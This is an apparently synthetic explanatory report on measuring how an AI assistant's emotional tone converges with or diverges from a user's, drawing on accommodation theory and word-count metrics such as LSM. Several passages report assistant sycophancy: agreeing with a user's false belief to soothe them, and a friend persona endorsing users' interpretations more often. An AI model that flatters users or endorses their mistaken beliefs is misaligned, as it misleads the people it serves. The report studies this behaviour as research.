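# Measuring how far an AI assistant's emotional tone departs from the user's over a conversation

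## What emotional register is, with an example conversation

Emotional register is the emotion that a message's wording expresses. "The train is late" and "The train is late AGAIN, I could scream" report the same fact in two different registers. A description of a register covers its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is), its arousal (how calm or agitated it is), and the kind of emotion, such as fear, anger, sadness or joy. People in conversation tend to adapt to each other's register, and language-model assistants do something similar, sometimes to the user's benefit and sometimes not. To measure this, a researcher scores the register of every message from both sides and compares the scores over the conversation.

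A language-model assistant is a program that answers typed messages by generating text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good replies and on ratings, so that it answers questions and requests instead of continuing the user's text.

A turn is one message from either side of a conversation, so five user messages and five replies make ten turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) counts turns this way in its test of whether assistants give way to a persistent user. An exchange is one user message together with its reply.

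Emotional register is a property of the wording, and it can differ from what the writer feels. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Mary catches her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. After he makes a few excuses, she remarks that he and his ex are chatting so happily, and asks whether he would like her to keep out of the way. Experts labelled her emotion as dissatisfaction or anger, though her words are polite and include "happily". On items like this one, none of the nine models tested got more than 38.33% right in English, while the best reached 60.28% where the speaker expressed the emotion openly. A measure of register would probably score Mary's sentence as mild, which would describe her wording correctly but be a poor guide to her feelings.

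### Valence, arousal and the kind of emotion

Individual words differ in both valence and arousal. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), a collection of human ratings for some 55,000 English words and phrases, lists "banquet" as more positive than "funeral" and "nervous" as higher in arousal than "lazy". A word's score on one scale doesn't determine its score on the other. Mohammad's instructions to raters give an example of each combination: a party is positive and active, a flower positive and inactive, a murderer negative and active, and someone negligent negative and inactive. In this report, valence runs from -1 to +1 and arousal from 0 (calm) to 1 (agitated). Mohammad's scales both run from -1 to 1, so his arousal scores need rescaling before they can be compared with the ones below.

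The two scales are much older than the lexicon. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed that emotion words lie on a circle, with one axis running from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to arousal. He asked 36 students to arrange eight such words around a circle so that opposites faced each other and similar feelings sat close together. Ten produced exactly the order he had predicted, and the typical student came close. Distress falls between displeasure and arousal on this circle, and depression between displeasure and sleepiness. Both are unpleasant, so a valence score alone would not distinguish an agitated, distressed message from a flat, depressed one. Because the students were sorting words rather than reporting their moods, the result fits register better than feeling.

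Two numbers still leave something out. "Afraid" and "angry" came out as neighbours on Russell's circle, and *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* likewise puts fear, anger and stress together in the unpleasant, high-arousal quarter. A furious message and a terrified one can therefore get nearly the same pair of scores, although few people would answer them in the same way. That is why the kind of emotion belongs in the description as well. (Mohammad has a third scale, dominance, which runs from powerless to in control and might separate the two.)

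Register also differs from style in the narrow sense of a person's habitual use of small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and negations. "I am so happy with it" and "I am so angry with it" contain the same grammatical words but express opposite moods. The literature often combines register and style. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) describes emotional alignment as mirroring the type and style of the other speaker's expressions, with replies that match their valence, so the term covers both. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) knowingly group style matching with emotional contagion for convenience. This grouping is unhelpful for measurement because a high score on one doesn't predict the score on the other.

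In social psychology, *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) describes three ways speakers respond to another person's style. In convergence, they adapt to become more similar to the other person. In divergence, they accentuate the differences, and in maintenance, they keep their own style whatever the other person does. The paper's example of divergence involves emotional tone. A student talks loudly and very expressively, and the professor answers softly and with neutral affect, hoping that the student will become more reserved.

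All three words apply to one feature at a time, so a reply can converge in valence while it maintains its arousal. They describe the movement, whatever its motive. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which applies the terms to language models and varieties of English, instead defines convergence as reducing differences in order to seek approval. That may be right about people, but a series of scores can show that an assistant moved toward the user without showing why.

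### Recognising, echoing, caring, agreeing

A reply to an upset person can do at least four things that readers easily confuse. It can recognise the emotion, express a similar emotion, show care about it, or agree with the belief behind it. For example, a user might write, "Sam hasn't answered me for three days. He obviously hates me, and I feel awful." The reply "Your message expresses sadness" only recognises the emotion. "Ugh, what a miserable week" expresses a similar emotion without naming the user's, showing care or commenting on Sam. "Stay and talk for as long as you like, I want to help" only shows care. "Yes, Sam hates you" coldly agrees with the belief.

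Research on empathy has names for the first three. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* distinguishes emotion recognition (detecting what others feel), emotion sharing (feeling it too) and empathic concern (warmth and compassion for someone having a bad time). *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* adds that in empathy proper, people who share a feeling still know it came from the other person, while in mere contagion they lose track of that. These definitions concern people's inner states, but we can inspect only an assistant's text, so "expressing a similar emotion" has to mean only using similar wording.

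Agreement with the user's belief is not on that list, and it causes most of the trouble. In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a user insists that the earth is flat and adds that their peers have just humiliated them for saying so. An assistant that agrees in order to soothe them is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. One that lectures on physics and ignores the humiliation also fails. A good reply maintains that the earth is round and is warm towards the user about the humiliation. Some definitions are less careful about this distinction. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) defines emotional validation as recognising, understanding and acknowledging a person's emotional states, thoughts and actions. Acknowledging a thought is close to accepting it, and the same paper warns that models may validate too early, too often or without good grounds.

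A real assistant can be good at recognition but weak at expression. Of the nine 2025 models that Lv and colleagues tested, GPT-5 was the best at naming openly expressed emotions in English, but it came last on "emotion matching", where judges compared replies in pairs for how well their tone suited the user. Its low ranking may partly reflect something other than tone, because GPT-5 also tended to answer distress with structured menus of advice, which judges may have disliked.

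The best evidence on care and agreement comes from Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies on nine behaviours. Soothing the user and endorsing their view of events were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Both roles made the replies more soothing than having no role, but the friend role also made them endorse the user's view more (by 0.21 standard deviations), while the therapist role made them endorse it less (by 0.10).

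One of the nine behaviours was emotional amplification, which means raising the intensity above that of the user's own message. It grouped statistically with endorsement, so heated wording and agreement are related. But amplification did not reliably differ between the roles, and the friend's extra endorsement came mainly from accepting the user's interpretations and moral judgments, often in a measured tone. A score of register would have missed most of this extra endorsement. Ordinary readers also missed some endorsement, as their majority vote caught 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Those two raters agreed only modestly about endorsement, so the 30 are presumably the clearer cases. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that the same form of reply can be good communication in one context and sycophancy in another, so the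 form alone does not show which it is.

### A failed exam, answered in three ways

In this invented conversation, a student writes to an assistant four times in one evening. The first message is only a little glum: "Got my statistics mark. 38, and the pass mark is 40. Not great." The student sends the second after reading the course rules: "It's compulsory. I can't start third year without it, and I studied for WEEKS." The third is panicked: "This is a nightmare!! They're going to throw me out, my parents will never forgive me, what do I DO??" The fourth is slightly calmer: "OK, there's a resit in August. Still shaking. I feel sick about telling my parents."

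Version A of the assistant echoes the student's panic. It answers the first message with "Two marks short, that's a bit of a shame," and the second with "Oh no, compulsory? After all those weeks? That's really worrying." It answers the third with "A nightmare!! Oh no, oh no, what now??" and the fourth with "August, OK, but telling your parents, ugh, that's still so scary." A neither confirms nor disputes the student's belief that the university will throw them out.

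Version B is cheerful throughout. It opens with "Only two marks off, you're so close!" and continues with "Weeks of study means you're nearly there already, how exciting!" It responds to the user's panic with "Every setback is a comeback waiting to happen, you've got this!" and to the resit date with "August is perfect, what a great summer project!" Lv and colleagues give a similar example of a failed reply, which they label toxic positivity. A user is disappointed because her boyfriend has cancelled a day at the amusement park that she spent a long time planning, and the reply is that this is a great chance to focus on herself.

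Version C acknowledges the distress and stays steady. Its first reply is "It's frustrating to miss the pass mark by two marks. Shall we look at what happens next?" and its second is "After weeks of work, it makes sense that this worries you. It would help to read the rules on resits now." At the height of the panic, it writes, "That's a frightening thought to be alone with. Nothing you've quoted says they will throw you out, though. All you need to do this evening is find out whether there's a resit." Its last reply is "You have a date in August to work toward. Telling your parents is still hard, and we could draft the first two sentences together."

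The scores below are illustrations too, chosen by hand to fit the wording and not the output of any instrument.

| Exchange | User valence | User arousal | A valence | A arousal | B valence | B arousal | C valence | C arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.2 | 0.3 | -0.2 | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.7 | -0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | -0.5 | 0.6 | -0.5 | 0.6 | +0.7 | 0.7 | -0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | -0.8 | 0.9 | -0.8 | 0.9 | +0.7 | 0.7 | -0.3 | 0.3 |
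| 4 | -0.6 | 0.7 | -0.6 | 0.7 | +0.7 | 0.7 | -0.2 | 0.3 |

A converges completely, with each reply following the user's change in register. B is a case of maintenance. The gap between its valence and the user's widens for three exchanges, but only because the user's register changes. C does some of each. Its valence falls and recovers with the user's, over a much smaller range, while its arousal stays at 0.3. In the fourth exchange, B and the user both have an arousal of 0.7, but B is excited while the student is afraid, and B hasn't adapted to the user at all. A single pair of equal values is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has matched the user.

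Most readers will prefer C, and the rubric of Chi and colleagues partly explains why. Its containment scale rates efforts to calm the person, and a reply scores well if it narrows what they have to deal with right now, as C does but A does not. A reply that only matches the user's intensity gets the lowest amplification score, so a test for escalation alone would not flag A. The rubric reflects a clinical view of good support, and Chi and colleagues did not track what happened to people after they read a reply.

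Lv and colleagues say that good matching is "unlike simple mirroring", which counts against A, but they then praise their model reply for a subdued register that "mirrors the user's disappointment". They don't say how far a reply should move toward the user's mood, and a measure needs that information. The size of the difference between the reply's tone and the user's can't settle this. A doesn't differ from the user at all, yet it still seems to over-accommodate, that is, to adapt more than the student would find fitting. B and C both differ from the user, and C is further away in arousal at the worst moment, but something other than difference alone must make one a help and the other a mistake.

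## When people adapt to each other: communication accommodation theory

Communication accommodation theory is a social psychology account of why people adapt their way of talking to each other and how listeners judge the result. It predicts that some differences between speakers will be useful, but the listener decides which ones. This makes it relevant to the failed exam, where Version C stayed much calmer than the student.

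The social psychologist Howard Giles began work on the theory in the early 1970s with Donald Taylor and Richard Bourhis. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory: A Look Back and a Look Ahead*, recall that sociolinguists at the time described how speech varied between social settings but did little to explain it. According to Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025), in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, the first study to use the name "speech accommodation" appeared in 1973 and examined French Canadians who moved toward the language of English-Canadian listeners, and the effect this had.

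Street and Giles set out the theory in 1982 as six propositions about speech. In 1987, Giles and three co-authors extended it to nonverbal behaviour and named it communication accommodation theory. By 1995 it had 17 propositions, which Gallois, Ogay and Giles cut to 11 because they suspected that having so many had made the theory hard to test. Giles and Gardikiotis also count 11 principles in the current version and describe a newer stage of research in which one of the speakers may be a machine.

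### Why people converge and diverge

One reason to converge is to win approval. People tend to like others who resemble them, so a speaker can become more likeable by talking more like the listener. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) cites Natale's finding that speakers with a stronger need for approval moved further toward their partner's loudness and pause length. It also cites a study of shops in Taiwan, where sales staff converged to customers more than customers converged to them, presumably because the customers had the money. The other reason to converge is that a shared way of talking takes less effort to follow and makes the other person easier to predict.

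People can diverge from another speaker to mark who they are. In 1977 Bourhis and Giles played survey questions in English to people who cared about being Welsh and were learning the language in a language laboratory. The speaker, who had a very English voice, asked at one point why they were bothering with a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners answered in broader Welsh accents than they had used for a neutral question. Some used Welsh words, and one woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. In a similar experiment with Flemish students, about half switched into Flemish when a French-speaking Belgian demeaned the Flemish in English, and nearly all switched when he did it in French.

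People also diverge to change what the other person is doing. In *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, Dragojevic, Gasiorek and Giles (2016) describe someone who slows down to get a fast-talking partner to slow down, and therapists who talk less so that their patients will talk more. The professor who answers a loud student softly has the same aim, and this motive best fits Version C's steady arousal. But the examples concern speed and amount of talk, so they don't show that calm wording calms a frightened reader.

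### What speakers do, what they intend and what listeners perceive

A speaker's behaviour, the intention behind it and the listener's impression can all differ. In 1982 Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire studied conversations between people of unequal status. The higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Their measured speech diverged, but both groups believed they were converging because each had adapted to a stereotype of how the other group talked.

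A speaker can also converge successfully without listeners recognizing it. Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe West Indian immigrants in a British city who thought they were adopting the speech of local white people, and who did sound indistinguishable from them. The white residents heard them as moving toward a working-class accent that the residents themselves were trying to lose.

Fowler and colleagues give an example closer to emotional register, in which a parent speaks softly to a screaming child to soothe the child and show care. The parent's behaviour diverges from the child's, but the parent intends to come closer and hopes the child will eventually converge on the quieter voice.

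The register gap is the assistant's valence or arousal minus the user's in the message it answers, so it depends only on behaviour. At the height of the student's panic, Version C has an arousal gap of -0.6 (0.3 minus 0.9). The parent's voice would also have a large negative gap if scored the same way, and so would the voice of a bored clerk who wanted the child out of the office. It isn't clear that an assistant has any intention, but the user may still read one into the text, and under this theory that reading affects how the user judges the reply.

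### Over- and under-accommodation

Under-accommodation, the opposite of over-accommodation, means adapting less than the listener finds fitting. Fowler and colleagues argue that no behaviour is inherently one or the other, because it depends on how the recipient judges it. Researchers have mostly studied this in conversations between generations. Some younger people over-accommodate older ones by using very simple sentences, exaggerated intonation and overfamiliar terms of address. Older people may under-accommodate by making painful disclosures that the younger person doesn't want to hear.

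Caporael and colleagues found that some nurses used baby talk with whole groups of elderly people in institutions, regardless of their abilities. Those who could manage for themselves resented it and found it demeaning, while those with much lower abilities found it nurturing and liked it. The habit is hard to break, since home-care assistants have kept talking this way even where their training firmly discouraged it.

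Over-accommodation can make a speaker less similar to the listener. The nurses adapted to a stereotype of a frail old person, and because their patients didn't use baby talk, a measure of similarity would have shown the nurses moving away from them. In the same way, an assistant that wrote "Oh, you poor little thing, don't you worry" to the student would over-accommodate without sounding anything like the student.

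Too much similarity can also offend. Giles and Smith found in 1979 that listeners felt patronised when a speaker converged on pronunciation, speed and content all at once. They preferred a speaker who converged only on speed and content. According to Dragojevic and colleagues, Giles and Smith suggested that each person has a tolerance for convergence and dislikes anything beyond it.

Listeners' reactions also depend on why they think a speaker converged or diverged. Simard, Taylor and Giles found in 1976 that people responded well to convergence when they attributed it to a wish to break down cultural barriers, and less well when they thought the situation had forced it. They were also more forgiving of divergence when they blamed the situation. Sometimes neither convergence nor divergence matters much. Ball and colleagues found that listeners in job interviews evaluated speakers by how well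 they followed the norms of the occasion.

This makes even Version B, the obvious failure among the three versions of the assistant, hard to classify. It never adapts its tone to the student, which looks like under-accommodation. But a student who hears "you've got this!" as the way people talk to children might well call it patronising, which would make it over-accommodation. The scores would be the same in both cases.

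### Strategies other than imitation

Convergence, divergence and maintenance all concern how similar two people's speech is. In 1988 Nikolas Coupland and colleagues argued that people accommodate in at least three other ways, which meet a listener's needs without necessarily making the speaker sound like the listener.

*Interpretability* means making oneself easier to understand, such as by using simpler words or checking that the listener has followed. An assistant does this when it explains the rules on resits in plain language. *Discourse management* means running the conversation to suit the other person, such as by letting the student keep talking about the parents when the course rules can wait. *Interpersonal control* concerns roles and power. Speakers can use interruptions and honorifics to keep people in their roles, or they can give the other person more freedom. In version C, the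 assistant takes charge of the student's evening when it says "All you need to do this evening is find out whether there's a resit", and some students would welcome this more than others.

*Emotional expression* joined the list later. Gallois, Ogay and Giles define it by the speaker's attention to the other person's emotional or relational needs, and they list reassurance, care and warmth as its forms. Dragojevic and colleagues likewise speak of conveying reassurance and comfort. The name is misleading, because neither definition requires the speaker to show the same emotion as the listener. A very calm reply can therefore contain a lot of emotional expression. Version A matches the student's register exactly but contains almost none.

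Researchers have also studied emotional expression in only a few settings, such as health care. Fowler and colleagues left it out of their core strategies for this reason and because it overlaps with discourse management. All of these strategies are also hard to observe from outside because they depend on the speaker's goal. Someone who keeps to one topic may want to be understood, to please the listener, or to stop them from raising something else.

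Fowler and colleagues collected some evidence on how much imitation matters compared with other kinds of accommodation. They asked 398 people in the United States to recall a recent conversation and rate the other person's part in it. Satisfaction with the conversation correlated at 0.66 with the impression that the other person had matched the respondent's style. The correlation was 0.82 for discourse management, which included respect for the respondent's views and a choice of enjoyable topics, and -0.78 for control, which included bossiness and interruptions.

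The same people rated both the behaviour and their own satisfaction from memory, so a general good impression would push all these figures up. The scale for matching also had only two questions, compared with sixteen for discourse management, and both asked about ways of communicating, not mood. The figures are therefore weak evidence about emotional matching. They do suggest that people can tell a partner who imitates them from one who attends to them, and that attention is linked to a satisfying conversation at least as strongly as imitation is.

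### Rival accounts, and what they predict for a panicked speaker

Communication accommodation theory predicts different responses to someone in a panic, such as the student in the third message, depending on the listener's motive. A listener who wants approval should converge and sound alarmed, while one who wants to reduce the panic should diverge and sound calm. Unless we know the motive, neither response would count against the theory.

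Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, psychologists of language, explain adaptation as a largely automatic process, without appealing to social motives. In their account of interactive alignment, hearing a word or a sentence structure makes it easier to retrieve, so the listener tends to reuse it in the next turn. Alignment at one level of language encourages alignment at others, until the two speakers share an understanding of the situation. A reply to "This is a nightmare!!" should therefore tend to repeat the word "nightmare" and use similarly short sentences.

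Whether it should also pick up the panic is less clear, because the account is about language and understanding and needs an additional assumption to cover emotion. *What is the link between emotional and communicative alignment in interaction?* (2013) offers one by proposing that emotional and communicative alignment are strongly but flexibly related. If that is right, alarm is the default response and a calm reply needs further explanation. Otherwise, a listener could borrow the panicked person's words and stay calm.

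Research on faces gives some reason to doubt that people catch emotions automatically. Hess and Fischer (2013), in *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation*, reviewed 40 studies that measured people's facial muscles, mostly while they looked at pictures or videos of emotional expressions. People smiled at smiles and frowned at frowns, but a frown can express anger, sadness or concentration, so it shows at most that the viewer also felt something unpleasant. The evidence was especially poor for fear, the emotion that matters most here. Of the eight studies that looked for mimicry of it, only one found activity in the muscle that raises the eyebrows in fear.

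Hess and Fischer propose that emotional mimicry depends on the relationship. People imitate someone's expression if they feel friendly, or at least neutral, toward that person and don't take the emotion as hostile. In one study they cite, observers in shops and libraries found that people returned 53% of smiles but only 7% of frowns. In another, viewers mimicked anger only when it was clearly aimed at a common enemy. Viewers might also frown at an angry face directed at them, but they would be reacting to the anger rather than mimicking it. Fischer and Hess (2017) add in *Mimicking emotions* that people refrain from mimicry when they want to keep an emotional distance. Researchers still debate the basic function of mimicry, and Diana and Kret, in *First predict, then bond*, put prediction before affiliation.

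A friend of the panicked speaker should therefore share the displeasure, though perhaps not the fear itself, and a rival should share neither. One result goes a little further, since people imitated an anxious voice more when it belonged to a member of their own group. Applying these findings to typed messages takes some extrapolation, because text has no face or voice, but the distinction between reacting to an emotion and reacting with it still applies. If a user is furious with the assistant and its reply turns curt, their tones have converged, but the assistant isn't showing sympathy.

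Judee Burgoon's interaction adaptation theory, from the 1990s, gives a clearer reason to expect calm. People enter a conversation with needs, expectations and wishes, and compare them with what the other person does. If the behaviour is better than what they had in mind, they tend to return it. If it is worse, they tend to compensate by moving the other way, to draw the other person back. Panic is more unpleasant than most people want a conversation to be, so the theory predicts that the listener will slow down and speak calmly. The prediction is weaker for someone who answers a crisis line and expects panic all day. It then depends on how much that expectation counts against the wish for the caller to feel better, which the theory doesn't specify.

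Brant Burleson asked which messages comfort people. He ranked supportive messages by how *person-centred* they are. The lowest-ranked messages deny or criticise the distressed person's feelings. Those in the middle offer sympathy or distraction but don't go into the feelings. The best ones acknowledge the feelings openly, treat them as legitimate and help the person talk them through. The ranking is a claim about what works, not about what listeners do spontaneously. For the panicked student, it favours a reply that recognises the fear, says that it makes sense and invites the student to say more.

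By that standard Version B does badly, because "Every setback is a comeback waiting to happen" brushes the fear aside. Version A's exclamations are sympathetic but go no further, so it would rank somewhere in the middle. Version C does better with "That's a frightening thought to be alone with", but it then goes straight to the rules without asking the student what the worst part is, so it would probably fall short of the top. Burleson's ranking is close to emotional expression as Gallois, Ogay and Giles define it, and it distinguishes better messages from worse ones. However, it doesn't specify how agitated the wording should be. A highly person-centred message could have an arousal of 0.2 or 0.6.

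### How far the theory gives a rule for an assistant

The closest thing to a rule is a principle that Giles and Gardikiotis include in the current version of the theory: well-calibrated accommodation improves rapport, understanding and satisfaction, and poorly calibrated accommodation reduces them. But if "well-calibrated" means whatever the listener finds fitting, the listener will be satisfied nearly by definition. The questionnaire of Fowler and colleagues has a similar problem. People's ratings of how well the other person had attuned to them correlated at 0.83 with their satisfaction, but the attunement questions asked whether the other person was considerate and made them feel "on the same wavelength", which is already a good part of what makes a conversation satisfying.

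The theory also doesn't specify how much a speaker should converge. Street and Giles warned as early as 1982 that approval need not rise steadily with convergence, and that listeners differ in how much discrepancy they tolerate. That suggests the best amount is somewhere between no convergence and complete convergence, but we can't use it to decide whether the reply to the panicked student should have an arousal of 0.3 or 0.5, or how much that value should change for a different student.

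Some of the theory also has no obvious application to an assistant. Many of its propositions concern speakers who belong to nations, generations or professions with a history between them. An assistant belongs to no such group, so it lacks the Welsh learners' reason to broaden their accents. Its remaining motives for divergence would be practical ones, to be understood and to change the other person's behaviour. The approval motive is harder to dismiss because training could produce the same effect. If the people whose ratings shape an assistant's training liked replies that sounded like them, the assistant could converge a great deal without wanting anyone's approval.

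The listener's half of the theory applies much better to AI assistants than the speaker's half, because the listener is still a person. Giles and Gardikiotis suggest that someone who works with a helpful assistant for a long time may come to think in terms of "myself and my assistant", whereas others may put people in one group and machines in another, but they leave the question open. If the findings on inferred motives also apply to assistants, users who believe that an assistant sounds warm only because a company built it that way should give it less credit for its warmth and forgive a flat reply more readily. Both predictions are testable, and both imply that two users could judge the same register differently for reasons unrelated to its valence or arousal.

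The theory is therefore more useful for choosing the questions in a test of assistants than for setting the pass mark. A tester would need to ask users whether a reply went too far or not far enough, separately for valence and arousal, and what they thought the assistant was trying to do. The scales of Fowler and colleagues don't separate over- from under-accommodation, so the tester would have to write these questions. Separating the two matters because one may be worse than the other. In one experiment that Giles and Gardikiotis cite, people rated robots that over-accommodated more favourably than robots that under-accommodated.

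## Measuring style matching by counting words

To test whether one speaker has converged on another, a researcher has to choose a feature and count it. Most computational studies of text have counted function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. These words are weak indicators of mood, but the methods for telling adaptation from coincidence also apply to emotional tone.

### Function words and the LIWC dictionaries

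The usual tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts the words of a text into categories using a word list for each, and reports the percentage of the text in each category. Chung and Pennebaker explain that, for an early version, judges rated how closely about 2,000 words and word stems related to several dozen categories. Some categories cover topics, such as religion and death, and others cover emotions. Measures of style matching leave both out and use the function words.

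Function words are useful because they are common. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) cites an estimate that they make up 0.05% of the English vocabulary but 55% of the words people use. They also depend less on topic than nouns and verbs do. Ireland and colleagues (*Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability*, 2011) imagine two friends describing their days, one at an office and one at a rock quarry. The friends' function words could be alike even though their nouns would have little in common.

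People also choose function words mostly without thinking, and neither speakers nor trained observers notice when two people use them similarly. This makes function words a good sign of unplanned adaptation in people. It is a weaker reason to use them to study a language model, which generates function words by the same process as all its other words.

### A score for how alike two speakers are

Language style matching (LSM) compares how often two speakers use each class of function word. Ireland and colleagues used nine classes: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers (words such as "few" and "much"). If a and b are the two speakers' percentages for one class, the score for that class is

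1 - |a - b| / (a + b)

Suppose prepositions make up 12% of the user's words and 8% of the assistant's. The difference is 4 and the sum is 20, so the score is 1 - 4/20, or 0.80. LSM is the average of the nine scores and runs from 0 to 1.

Because the formula divides by the sum of the two rates, a small difference lowers the score more when the word class is rare. Rates of 12% and 11% score 0.96, while 2% and 1% score 0.67. In one speed date that Ireland and colleagues print, negations made up 1.89% of one person's words and none of the other's, so that class scores 0. A single "no" among 53 words would produce that rate. In another date, the personal pronoun rates were further apart, at 10.53% and 12.96%, but they score 0.90.

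The published formula also adds 0.0001 to the sum to avoid dividing by zero when neither speaker uses a class of words. The score in that case is 1, so two people who never used a negation count as a perfect match on negations, although neither has done anything to match the other.

### Who adapted to whom

LSM gives the same result if the two speakers change places, so it can't show who adapted. Suppose an assistant starts with 12% prepositions and the user with 8%. If the assistant drops to 8%, the score rises from 0.80 to 1. It rises by the same amount if the user climbs to 12% instead. (A variant called reciprocal LSM, used in *Does It Matter What I Say?*, does give each speaker a separate score.)

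Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found direction in the order of the messages, since people can adapt only to what they have already read. Their measure asks whether each message contains a feature at least once. It takes the chance that a reply has the feature given that the message it answers had it, and subtracts the reply's overall chance of having it. Here are invented counts for negations in 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant:

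| | Reply has a negation | Reply has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message has a negation | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| User's message has none | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 40 replies to user messages that contain a negation, 18 (45%) also contain one. Across all replies, 30% do. The assistant's convergence score is therefore 0.45 minus 0.30, or 0.15. The user's score comes from the same calculation, applied to the messages the user writes after each of the assistant's replies. If the user negates in 40% of messages whether or not the assistant's last reply had a negation, the user's score is 0.40 minus 0.40, or 0. These scores would mean that only the assistant is adapting. A negative score would mean divergence.

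The subtraction also corrects for people who wrote alike before they met. Two people who constantly use negations will often "match," but the measure counts only a rise above a person's usual rate with that partner.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2012) point out in *Echoes of Power* that the score can't be larger than the share of messages that lack the feature. In the table, the assistant negates in 45% of replies to messages with a negation and in 20% of replies to messages without one. Multiplying that difference of 0.25 by the 60% of messages that lack a negation gives the score of 0.15. If the user negated in 90% of messages and the assistant's two rates stayed the same, the score would be only 0.025. If the user negated in every message, the score would be 0, because there would be no messages without a negation to compare with.

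This makes it risky to compare the two sides of a chatbot conversation. In the GPT-4o conversations studied in *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026), the median user message had 18 words and the median reply had 271. A reply that long almost always contains a preposition, which leaves the user hardly any room to score on prepositions. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied the directional measure to ChatGPT logs and found that the assistant's average was about twice the user's. Some of that difference could come from the ceiling.

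### What to compare a score with

Two strangers writing in the same language share many habits, so even an LSM of 0.77 may not mean that they adapted to each other. The score has to be compared with a baseline, either the similarity expected without adaptation or the similarity between people in the same setting.

The simplest baseline is random pairing. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues shuffled their Twitter messages into "fake turns", pairs of unrelated messages, and counted how often both contained a given feature. Real pairs shared features more often. This shows that messages in a conversation resemble each other but doesn't explain why, since friends may write alike or be discussing the same thing.

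Chen and colleagues paired each user message with the assistant's previous reply, and also with a random assistant reply from another user's conversation. They scored each pair by cosine similarity rather than LSM, comparing the relative frequencies of ten word classes in the two messages. They then used a regression to estimate how much more similar users' messages were to their own assistant's replies than to the random ones, and whether that difference grew from turn to turn.

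A positive result for the user could still mean that the assistant had adapted in its earlier reply, so Chen and colleagues also ran the comparison in the other direction. They also found that the result depends on which random partners are drawn. Two versions of the analysis, with different draws, gave p-values of 0.056 and 0.003 for growth on the user's side. The growth was positive and significant in all ten repeats with new draws, but a tester who drew partners only once could have found it either significant or not.

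The most demanding baseline is a person's reply to the same message. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave sixteen language models the opening turns of existing conversations and had them write the next turn. They compared each model's reply with the human speaker's original reply and with a random line from the same collection. A model has over-converged if it matches the previous message more closely than the human did.

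The difficulty of that test depends on how much the human replies match. In film scripts, the original replies showed more matching than random lines on only one of the nine word classes, so a model could over-converge there with very little matching. Over-convergence also differs from over-accommodation, which depends on what the listener finds fitting, and the study didn't ask any listeners.

A baseline for chance variation is also useful. Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, compared real German counselling e-mails with invented and role-played ones, and found median LSM scores of 0.794 and 0.768. To check whether chance could explain such a small difference, they resampled the real conversations and compared the samples with each other. The two sets of scores differed more than the samples did in 95% of these comparisons, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

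### Steady adaptation and growing similarity

Whether adaptation appears to increase over a conversation can depend on the measure. Blevins found no consistent trend in the directional scores from turn to turn, while Chen and colleagues found that users' pronoun use slowly became more like the assistant's. Blevins notes that these findings can both be true.

The directional score can stay the same while the user's word use moves closer to the assistant's. For example, an assistant might write "you" in 60% of its messages throughout a conversation. Early on, the user writes "you" in 20% of messages overall and in 30% of those that follow a "you" from the assistant, so the directional score is 0.10. Later the figures are 40% and 50%, and the score is still 0.10. But if we put the overall rates into the LSM formula, similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.80. This is because LSM compares the two speakers'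 overall rates, while the directional score measures how much more often than usual the user writes "you" right after the assistant does.

A user's style can become more like an assistant's without the user adapting to it. Chen and colleagues found that users wrote "I" and "me" less as conversations went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o because it seldom uses those words. But a comparable decline appeared in telephone conversations between people, so speakers may just refer to themselves less once a conversation is under way.

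### Where the counts go wrong

Short messages are the worst problem for a turn-by-turn test, because one more "a" or "no" can change a score a lot. The student's first message about the failed exam has 13 words, if the two numbers count as words, and one of the 13 is an article. Version A's reply has two articles in nine words, and Version C's has one in 17. The article scores are therefore 0.51 for A and 0.87 for C, although A matched the student's valence and arousal exactly. All three versions score 0 on negations because the student wrote "not" and none of the replies used a negation.

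Researchers usually deal with this by combining text from several turns, which loses the detail of single turns. Ireland and colleagues calculated one score for each speed date, from about 430 words per person, and *Interpersonal coordination in communication* used two-minute stretches of Hungarian speech.

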